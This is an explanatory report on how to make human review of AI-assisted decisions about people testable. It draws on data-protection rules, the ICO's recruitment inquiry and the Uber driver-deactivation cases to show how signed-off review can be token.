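# Designing testable human-review controls for AI-assisted decisions

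## What turns a promise of human checking into a control that can be tested

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide about people often promise that staff will check the output. Lenders, employers, insurers, benefit offices and immigration authorities make AI-assisted decisions, which are decisions about a person in which an AI system supplies a score, recommendation, summary or draft and a human has the job of deciding. The promise matters most for an adverse decision, one that refuses, removes or reduces something a person has or seeks.

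If an organisation promises only that staff will check its AI system's output, no observation could show that it had broken the promise. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because its system misread a payslip, and the applicant complains. The lender can point to an employee who had the score on screen for four seconds, a team that looks at one refusal in fifty, or a manager who went through the month's refusals after the letters had gone out. In each case staff checked the output. The wrong refusal doesn't show that the promise was broken either, because the lender never promised that the check would find errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the same weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They argue that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement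 could pass as compliant, and an organisation can always defend its choice in hindsight as the best one possible.

In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, asks what the person was checking, what failure they had to spot, what information they had and what happened after they approved. A human-review control is a written rule that settles such questions in advance, specifically enough that an outsider can establish whether staff followed it and whether it worked. The outsider needs both findings because staff can follow a rule that doesn't work.

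### Three roles for the human

Discussions of human oversight often conflate three roles. A reviewer examines the AI output in a single case and can accept, correct or reject it before the decision takes effect. Someone monitoring the system looks at its results across many cases, for example to check whether its accuracy is falling. An appeal officer reconsiders a decision after the person affected has objected. The main subject here is the review of individual cases before decisions take effect, and monitoring and appeals are discussed only where they are relevant to it.

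At a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on a common definition of human oversight. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that the organisation assigns the duty to particular people and trains them for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an overseer's presence alone does not make it effective. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible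 for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

The framework's hiring example shows why the roles need separate rules. Applicants record video answers, and software transcribes them and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and a bad transcript can lower the score. A hiring manager is warned about audio quality and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness problem. The hiring manager, reviewing one video, cannot see that a whole group is scoring low. The technician can see the pattern and stop the software, but does not judge whether a particular applicant deserves an interview. The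 framework's layers of oversight do not include appeals, which would be a poor substitute for review because they reach only the applicants who object, and only after the rejection.

The hiring example is still unfinished as a control, because an auditor could not use the completed form to establish that a hiring manager had broken a rule. It leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training and discretion. It sets no transcription error rate above which the manager must disregard the score, and it lists limited time as a risk but does not say how many minutes each applicant should get. Gaube and colleagues offer their template as a flexible aid to documentation, and it was useful for that purpose. Filling it in exposed the danger that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

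### The questions a control must answer

A rule that an outsider can test has to answer nine questions:

- Which cases does a person review: all of them, every adverse decision, or a sample?
- Which reviewer does the work, and with what training?
- Of whom is the reviewer independent?
- At what moment does the review take place?
- What source material does the reviewer have?
- What power does the reviewer have over the outcome?
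- How much time does each case get?
- What record does the review leave?
- What happens when the control fails?

A check can fail because its rules omit a detail that looks administrative, such as whether the reviewers must work independently. Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, but requiring two people does not make their checks independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that the practice ranges from truly independent verification to "primed" confirmation, where the second nurse starts from the first nurse's conclusion. Each nurse may also rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

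For a similar reason, review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the approval has to apply to the exact version that is sent out. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway.

Source material means the original records the AI system used to produce its output, such as a transcript, an application or a scan. In another of Hopkins's cases, AI-generated court transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and then contacted the transcriber, who had not certified any of the AI-generated transcripts. Reading those transcripts more closely would not have exposed the forgery. Similarly, a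 reviewer who receives only an AI summary can judge whether it is coherent but not whether it is true.

Power is the ability to override the AI output. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to do this. Under United Kingdom law, a decision counts as solely automated unless it has meaningful human involvement, which means review with real influence on the outcome.

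Time is a matter of arithmetic. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the condition for substantive review is

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Take an invented office with 400 refusals a week, each needing 15 minutes. That comes to 100 hours of reviewing. If three reviewers have 25 hours each, the office is 25 hours short, and it must either leave 100 refusals unread or cut every review to about 11 minutes. The same work cites evidence from patent offices on what a cut of this kind does: when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has per application, the examiner searches less and grants more, and the patents granted are less likely to be valid.

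The record should include each override, the reviewer's reason and the final outcome. Without the outcome, nobody can tell a good override from a bad one. The last question, about failure, covers ordinary events such as a sick reviewer or a growing backlog, as well as the discovery that reviewers have been missing a particular error. The rule should state whether decisions wait when no reviewer is free, and who reopens past cases when an error is found. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) go further and recommend that an organisation set in advance the failure threshold at which it withdraws the system.

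### Why a signature proves little

A reviewer can have the time, the records and the authority and still accept a wrong output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even diligent reviewers. When a system is right nearly every time, its users learn to expect that checking will find nothing, and when it does err, the output is usually plausible. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a gap that widens with use, because each satisfactory experience increases reliance while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. They sketch this mechanism but did not measure it. They do cite studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and in which explanations did not reliably help.

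AI assistance can improve human review despite this bias. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on court rulings against defendants who have not responded to a claim. People who reviewed these cases with an AI assistant were more accurate and faster than people who worked without one, with time savings of 24 to 34 per cent depending on the legal requirement under review. People who design a control therefore need to test whether reviewers catch errors, rather than assume that they will or won't.

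The usual evidence, a signature or a click on "approve", cannot settle the matter. It proves that somebody using the reviewer's account was present at a certain time. What that person read, compared or considered leaves no trace in it. Researchers behind *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared the two kinds of evidence directly, in 45 gynaecological operations that a hospital had recorded on video. According to the patients' electronic records, staff had completed 89 per cent of the checklist items. The video showed 47 per cent. This was a single operating room, and the size of the gap may differ elsewhere, but the staff knew the checklist well and the stakes were high. Financial auditors take the same view of a manager's sign-off, which in the words of the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.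 (The PCAOB is the American regulator of company auditors.)

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. If reviewers leave 98 per cent of outputs unchanged, the system may be very good, or the review may be what Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally in place but has no practical capacity for independent judgment. They caution against confusing the two.

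### Testing the design, then the operation

Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished two ways a control can fail, and the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing financial controls, sets a separate test for each. A design test checks whether the control would prevent or catch the error it is aimed at if competent people with the necessary authority followed it exactly. An operating test checks whether, over a period, people followed the control and it worked.

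A hypothetical lender uses an AI system that sometimes mistakes a fortnightly wage for a monthly one, and so recommends refusing people who earn enough. As a control, the lender requires an underwriter to read the system's summary of the case and approve or reject the recommendation before any refusal letter goes out. Even an underwriter who does this perfectly will approve the mistaken refusals, because the summary gives the wrong income, the recommendation follows from that income, and nothing else on the screen contradicts them. The control therefore fails its design test, and the lender can learn this without examining any live cases.

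The lender therefore rewrites the rule so that the underwriter must work out the income from the payslips and enter it before the system displays its recommendation. This would expose the error if underwriters followed the rule exactly, and the operating test checks whether they do. After three months, a tester compares the system's logs with the files and finds an income figure in every file, but in a fifth of them the underwriter copied the figure from the application form without opening the payslips. The control's design is sound, but it fails the operating test. More training on automation bias would not have fixed the original rule, and another redesign may do little for this one if underwriters skip the payslips because they have no time.

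For an operating test, *AS 2201* ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking alone is not sufficient, so the lender cannot rely only on a survey in which underwriters confirm that they always read the payslips. The strongest evidence comes from a tester who takes finished files, recalculates the incomes and compares the results.

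Even this shows only how reviewers dealt with the errors that happened to occur, which may have been few. Testers can therefore place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue to measure whether reviewers notice them. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct or reject. If the lender seeds 40 files with a wrong income and underwriters correct or reject 26 of them, their catch rate for that error is 65 per cent.

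Reviewers' performance should be measured separately for each type of error. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff faced eight planted errors and hazards while giving an opioid drug. The median participant found or avoided six. Only 55 per cent noticed a documented allergy and 55 per cent noticed the wrong drug, while 95 per cent drew up the correct volume. The median participant performed one of the seven items in the double-check. An overall figure would have hidden these weaknesses, so a control should name the errors it is meant to catch, and its testers should plant those errors.

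*Counting the Bandages* (2026) cautions that seeded defects can overstate detection, presumably because invented mistakes are often cruder than natural ones. Laboratory results also cannot safely replace a test in the organisation's own queue. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies of oversight use artificial verification tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI systems in real settings is only beginning.

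The remaining objection is cost. Langer and colleagues note that checklists are cheap and can confirm that training took place or that a stop button exists, while empirical tests of whether overseers detect errors need time and specialist skill. They also leave open how often an organisation should repeat such tests after a system update or a change of staff. One solution they propose is to start with the checklist and use empirical testing where its results are unclear. That order seems too lenient for adverse decisions, because a clear checklist result does not show whether anyone catches a wrong refusal. A modest set of seeded files could test this for far less than a controlled study, provided that someone removes the files before they produce a letter to a real applicant.

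## What regulators count as meaningful review, and how UK recruiters fell short

Data-protection law gives organisations a reason to claim that a human reviews their AI-assisted decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The restriction does not apply if a human has a real part in the decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, by the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), quotes a joint warning from European regulators that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". According to a paper of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the EU's Court of Justice has also held that a decision counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically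 generated probability, even when a human makes the final decision. The case concerned Schufa, a German credit-scoring agency.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the regulation, the UK GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, reports that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive regime with safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about it, let them put their side, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the outcome. These articles impose none of those duties if the decision had meaningful human involvement. A lender is therefore exempt if its underwriters genuinely review each refusal, but it will also appear exempt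 if they only click "approve", until somebody checks what they do.

The Act sets no threshold for "meaningful". Organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision falls outside the definition even if the officer who had that opportunity never used it.

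Article 22 still applies in the EU, although the European Commission has proposed rewriting it. In May, the law firm Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) noted that the EU had not loosened its limits on automated recruitment. On 16 October, Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) still described Article 22 as the rule in force and linked it to an 825-million-euro fine on Uber.

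### What each text asks of a reviewer

The most specific account of meaningful involvement comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. In the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the regulator lists five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
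- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the reviewer to apply it to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the human took part. Two commonly claimed forms of involvement do not count: designing the system, which happens long before any real decision, and only typing in the data.

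These criteria are a proposal, and comments on them closed on 29 May 2026, according to the ICO's consultation page (2026). Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator expected to finish the guidance that summer, but in *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, the ICO still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". The previous version remains available from the ICO until the final text appears. A statutory code of practice will follow, probably not before 2027, and will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

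The ICO's toolkit for auditing AI systems covers reviewers' working conditions, which the draft guidance leaves out. Its page *Human review* tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, make sure they are independent, and write their reporting lines into job descriptions. Organisations should also log every override and the reasons for it. The toolkit still cites the old Article 22, but its practical measures do not depend on that article.

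The Dutch authority went into even more detail in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, which it put out for consultation in March 2025 and published in final form that July. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the final version as a set of examples and questions on people, technology and design, process, and governance, the same four themes as the draft. The draft was not meant as a checklist, since not every question suits every process. Its questions include whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they have more information than the algorithm had, and whether they suffer for disagreeing with it.

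California's privacy regulations define the technology they cover partly by the level of human involvement. A business's system falls outside the definition if a person knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. All three conditions must hold, so a manager with full authority who looks only at a score does not satisfy them.

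The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a matter of product safety. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The most concrete requirement applies when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another biometric feature. The organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this rule in areas such as policing and border control. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and,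 for some systems, August 2028.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a template for state agencies, is the least demanding text here. Each agency uses it to name what a person must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that they take responsibility for it. An ordinary sign-off, such as closing a ticket, often satisfies the requirement.

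| Text | Reviewer | Timing | Evidence | Authority | Workload | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO draft guidance | Trained and qualified to understand the system | Before the decision applies | Relevant data and factors | Discretion to alter the decision | Not stated | How the human took part |
| ICO audit toolkit | Qualified, trained and independent | "Appropriate stages" | Not stated | Able to challenge decisions and influence senior staff | Manageable caseload, appropriate time | Each override, with reasons |
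| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consultation draft | Able to decide without the algorithm, and understands it | Before the final decision | All relevant factors, including some the algorithm lacks | Can overrule without fear of punishment | Enough time, no fixed unit | Written policy; override rate |
| California regulations | Can interpret and use the output | Not stated separately | Output and other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | Not stated | None in the definition |
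| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained and supported; two people for biometric matches | During use; before any action on a biometric match | Output that the overseer can interpret | Can disregard or reverse the output | Not stated | The system's logs |
| State of Oregon template | A named, approved person | Before release or decision | Key facts, with sources | Approves release | Not stated | Review log if the agency sees fit |

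### Which demands an outsider can test

Timing is the easiest demand to test. An auditor can compare the time of each review with the time the letter went out, and any letter sent before its review is a breach. In a letter of August 2025, the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly required that when an algorithm selects someone as a risk, any significant consequences begin only after meaningful human intervention. The two-person rule for biometric matches is almost as easy to test, because an auditor can see whether the file holds two separate verifications. The auditor would also have to check that the second person did not see the first one's answer.

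Authority is harder to test, because a reviewer can have it on paper but lack it in practice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic warning that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the warning to the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the record. The draft also cites research on Polish job centres, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm, though an auditor who read only the rules would have found that staff had full power to override it. A better test is to give a reviewer a file that plainly calls for an override and time how long the override takes.

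The demand for evidence leaves a larger gap because "relevant data and factors" could mean only what is on the reviewer's screen or everything bearing on the case. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a human-resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. In a similar case in the Dutch draft, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. Clocking-in data would not show the appointment, so a manager who reviewed only that data could satisfy the ICO's example and still issue an unjust warning. A control for this decision would have to name the leave calendar as source material and require the manager to ask the employee for an explanation when the calendar doesn't provide one.

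An organisation could test whether a reviewer is "suitably trained" with little effort. The term has no pass mark, but the Dutch authority provides questions that could form an exam: which inputs most affect the algorithm's output, how the output changes when a variable changes, which groups the algorithm may flag more often, and how often it makes mistakes. The organisation would still have to decide what score a reviewer needs before handling real cases.

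None of the six texts specifies how many minutes a reviewer should spend on a case. The ICO's toolkit calls for a manageable caseload, and the Dutch authority says there is no ideal amount of time because it depends on the decision. The authority suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long they need, using synthetic files if necessary. This gives an organisation a figure it can defend. For example, a hypothetical lender that found a careful review takes 12 minutes could set a written limit of 25 refusals per reviewer per day, which is five hours of work, and an outsider could check the logs against that limit.

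Regulators ask for records of human review, but often focus on the wrong cases. An override log shows only where reviewers disagreed with the system, while rubber-stamping does its harm in the cases where they agreed. The Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together privacy regulators from many countries, adopted a *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) that calls for reviewers to document their decisions, particularly rejections of the system's output. Records of rejections help an organisation find faults in the system. To show that the review was real, the organisation also needs evidence of work on the accepted cases, such as a figure the reviewer took from the source document.

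Seeded errors, which regulators call mystery shopping or secret shopping, would provide the most direct evidence. The ICO, the Dutch authority and the Global Privacy Assembly all suggest the method but leave it optional, and none sets a target catch rate. The ICO's toolkit lists it under "options to consider", separately from the ways to meet the regulator's expectations. An organisation could therefore follow every firm recommendation in these texts and still not know whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

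The Dutch authority also warns that reviewers who feel too closely monitored may become less willing to challenge an algorithm openly. The Global Privacy Assembly sensibly suggests judging reviewers by whether they did the prescribed work, not by the outcome of the decision. A reviewer who opened the records and recorded their reasons but missed a subtle seeded error should not face the same consequences as one who never opened the records.

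### When a sample is enough

The UK and Oregon texts conflict little on sampling because they mostly address different uses. The ICO insists on review of every decision about a person, while the State of Oregon accepts that reviewing a sample may be sufficient human review for repetitive processes. Oregon's example is optical character recognition, the conversion of scanned pages into text, and it appears in guidance on low-risk internal uses that do not affect anyone's rights. For higher-risk uses, Oregon's template requires a more detailed account of the risks, the review and the safeguards.

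Some of the conflict remains, because a repetitive process can supply the data for a decision about a person. Suppose a benefits office scans 1,000 application forms and the software misreads the income on 20 of them. Staff check a random sample of 50 forms. On average they will find one of the 20 errors, and they have a better than one-in-three chance of finding none. The remaining errors pass into the benefit calculations, where a reviewer who sees only the converted text cannot notice them.

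Sampling of this kind is a sound way to monitor the software, since repeated samples would give the office a fair idea of the error rate, but it gives almost no protection to the person whose form the software misread. The office could reasonably sample the scans and also require a reviewer to open the original form before every refusal.

The Global Privacy Assembly allows a further exception where a system makes decisions too fast or in too great a number for anyone to monitor each one. Because meaningful oversight may be impossible in these situations, it suggests substitutes such as analysing samples. Under the UK rules, an organisation in that position would be making solely automated decisions and would have to give people the statutory safeguards. That seems better than treating the sample as a review.

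### The candidates nobody read

On the same day as its draft guidance, the ICO published the results of an inquiry into automated recruitment. It had spoken with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, as Chambers reports in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most believed that their software only supported decisions. In its report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, however, the ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were, in practice, using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

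The tools typically analyse written applications and skills tests and score each candidate's suitability, or "fit". The recruiter chooses how much weight to give to qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness. Employers told the ICO that they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. They argued that a human was therefore making the decision. But they could not consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

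In one case study in the report, a dashboard marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can also open the candidate's answers and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped these rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions in law.

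The employer in this example had done much of what regulators ask. It had trained the manager, and the source material was one click away. The manager had the authority to move a red candidate forward and acted before any rejection went out. But the employer had no rule that someone had to open the answers, and no check on whether anyone did. A log of the manager's clicks would show a human decision for every candidate, whether or not anyone had opened the answers.

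The legal test applies to the decision about each person, so one process can contain both real and token review. In the same competition, a manager weighs a green candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects a red candidate with a click. Any figure for the whole process mixes the two. For example, if a manager spent 20 minutes on each of 30 green candidates and five seconds on each of 270 red ones, the average would be about two minutes, which might pass for a quick but genuine screening. An auditor who separated the figures by colour would see the problem immediately. This neglect is more serious because the candidates who get no review are the ones who receive an adverse decision.

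Employers should apply the same separation when they use seeded errors. They could take an application that experienced recruiters have judged strong, show it as red on the dashboard, and see whether the manager overrides the rating. Testing with green candidates would measure attention to applications that managers already examine.

Surveys cannot establish how common the problem is, because they record what organisations believe about themselves. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. The ICO also infers that many systems keep some human involvement, because just 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported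 using automated decision-making in 2024. The recruitment inquiry weakens that inference considerably, since most of the employers it covered would also have described their tools as decision support. By contrast, the recruitment report cites a survey of 1,000 UK human-resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

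The ICO gives employers two ways to comply. They can change their processes so that every candidate gets meaningful human involvement, or they can accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The second may be the more honest choice for an employer with thousands of applicants. If reviewing each application took six minutes, an invented figure, 5,000 applications would take 500 hours. An employer that cannot spare that time would do better to tell candidates that software made the decision and offer to have a person review it than to keep a manager's name on the rejections.

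Opening every application would not remove the influence of the score. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked participants to screen comparable applicants from different racial groups, in some conditions with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one group. When participants worked alone or with an unbiased system, they chose the groups at about equal rates. With a biased system, their choices shifted strongly towards the group it favoured. This was an experimental task with simulated recommendations, so the size of the effect may differ among recruiters who know the job they are filling. The experiment still matters for the ICO's remedy because the participants did look at the applicants and were free to disagree with the system.

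Dashboard design can reduce the pressure, though probably not eliminate it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a red signal can imply guilt or failure before the reviewer has read anything, and that people tend to hold on to the first information they see. It suggests having reviewers make some decisions before the algorithm does, so that the organisation can compare the two. It also suggests mixing randomly chosen cases with those the algorithm has selected. In recruitment, the manager could read the answers and record a provisional judgement before the colour appears. An employer could test whether this helps by comparing how often managers rescue wrongly marked candidates when the colour appears before and after that judgement.

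### Whether rules on oversight do more harm than good

Ben Green, a researcher on government use of algorithms, doubts that better rules for reviewers can provide this much protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to the system when it is wrong and sometimes override it when it is right. The policies still help agencies justify adopting systems that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial. The public gets only the appearance of a safeguard, and front-line workers can be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing.

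The Dutch draft records a September 2024 discussion in which Green and Ben Wagner, another researcher on human oversight, warned that human intervention can act as a "band-aid" on a process that is already broken. Reviewers may then be blamed for harm that began with the algorithm's design or the decision to deploy it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, that supports this warning. The report describes advisers who had the authority to override a system's classifications but often could not intervene effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation.

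Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before deploying an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification. The agency could cite its reviewers as a reason to go ahead only if it had shown that they catch the system's errors.

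The best reply starts from errors that no approval process can foresee. The Dutch authority mentions a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary sum into a sign of fraud, and an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. A caseworker can quickly recognise either. An agency could pass Green's test with a system that is accurate on average and still harm the people in these cases if nobody read their files. There is also evidence that humans and AI systems can work well together. In the experiment on default judgments, for example, AI assistance made human reviewers both faster and more accurate. On this view, poor oversight is a reason to give reviewers better evidence, more time and more authority. The privacy regulators in the Global Privacy Assembly recommend human oversight, but state that it is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system and that organisations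 must decide separately whether to use AI in a given context.

This reply defends human review but not the present rules, most of which let an organisation assume that its review works. In the United Kingdom, an employer that believes its managers are reviewing candidates will see no need to offer those candidates the statutory safeguards. The recruitment inquiry found employers in much this position. Green is right that the organisation should have to produce evidence that its review works, and a trial with seeded errors before launch would be a reasonable minimum. The organisation would also have to repeat the trial once the system is in use, since managers who read every application in a two-week pilot may only be glancing at those rated red by the third month.

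## Uber's driver deactivations: review before the decision takes effect

Uber offers trips to its drivers through an app, so a driver whose account is deactivated loses the trips and the income from them. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Uber's software deactivated drivers for several years without even the click that the hiring managers in the ICO's inquiry had to make before a rejection went out.

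### How a driver lost the account

The software monitored drivers' behaviour and customers' reviews, and either could lead to a deactivation, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of behaviour that raised a suspicion of fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. When the system flagged possible fraud, it temporarily blocked the driver's account.

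Low ratings could have a more lasting effect. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the system temporarily deactivated drivers whose customer reviews were too low and permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low. In both cases, drivers lost the income as soon as the deactivation began. The law firm Pearl Cohen considers the decisive point in the case to be that no human was involved between the software's finding and its effect on the driver.

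Suppose a driver leaves a motorway to avoid an accident and takes a route six kilometres longer than usual. The software detects a longer trip and a higher fare. A reviewer who checked that evening's traffic reports could clear the driver in a few minutes, but if the block has already begun, the driver loses money during the review and for however many hours the case waits beforehand.

### The fine and Uber's answer

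In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights organisation, took a complaint from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French privacy regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, which it confirmed publicly four days later. It found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about these decisions. According to PPC Land, the fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

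CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It does not list permanent deactivations for fraud.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber "no longer" removes drivers permanently by automated means alone, which would suggest that it once did. However, Gore-Langton was relaying a statement to Reuters, so the paraphrase may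 explain the difference.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes all drivers whom the software blocked on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published its own count.

The sources also differ on dates. The EDPB places the incidents between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton and CTV News' *Netherlands fines Uber 825m euros for suspending driver accounts* give 2020 as the start. The earlier date deserves more weight because it comes from the regulators, and 2020 may be the year of the French complaint. In Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber says that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", which is consistent with an end in 2022 but gives no date. An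 organisation that fixes such a process should record exactly when the new rule went live so that it can work out which past deactivations to reopen.

### Two reviewers and no proof of what they did

In a separate dispute in the Dutch courts, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to permanently deactivate them for alleged fraud. Uber explained that software first flagged possible fraud and a specialised risk team then investigated, following internal protocols and using its own knowledge and experience. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted in 2021, based on this explanation, that there had been meaningful human intervention.

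On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", which made the decisions solely automated.

The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out what was missing. The fraud software applied dozens of rules, and Uber's protocol required staff to examine other facts as well before they confirmed a fraud. But Uber did not explain to the court how the staff had influenced these particular decisions. Nor did the court see any evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the court could not point to examples or numbers of drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding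 whether to make it permanent. (WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention, but this conflicts with its own account of the court's reasoning and with the other reports of the judgment.)

The remaining driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

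The two courts heard much the same description of the review process. It was fairly demanding on paper, requiring two reviewers to look beyond the software's signal and reach a unanimous decision. The first court accepted this description as sufficient, while the second looked for evidence that staff had followed the process in these cases. Auditors make the same distinction between a control's design and its operation.

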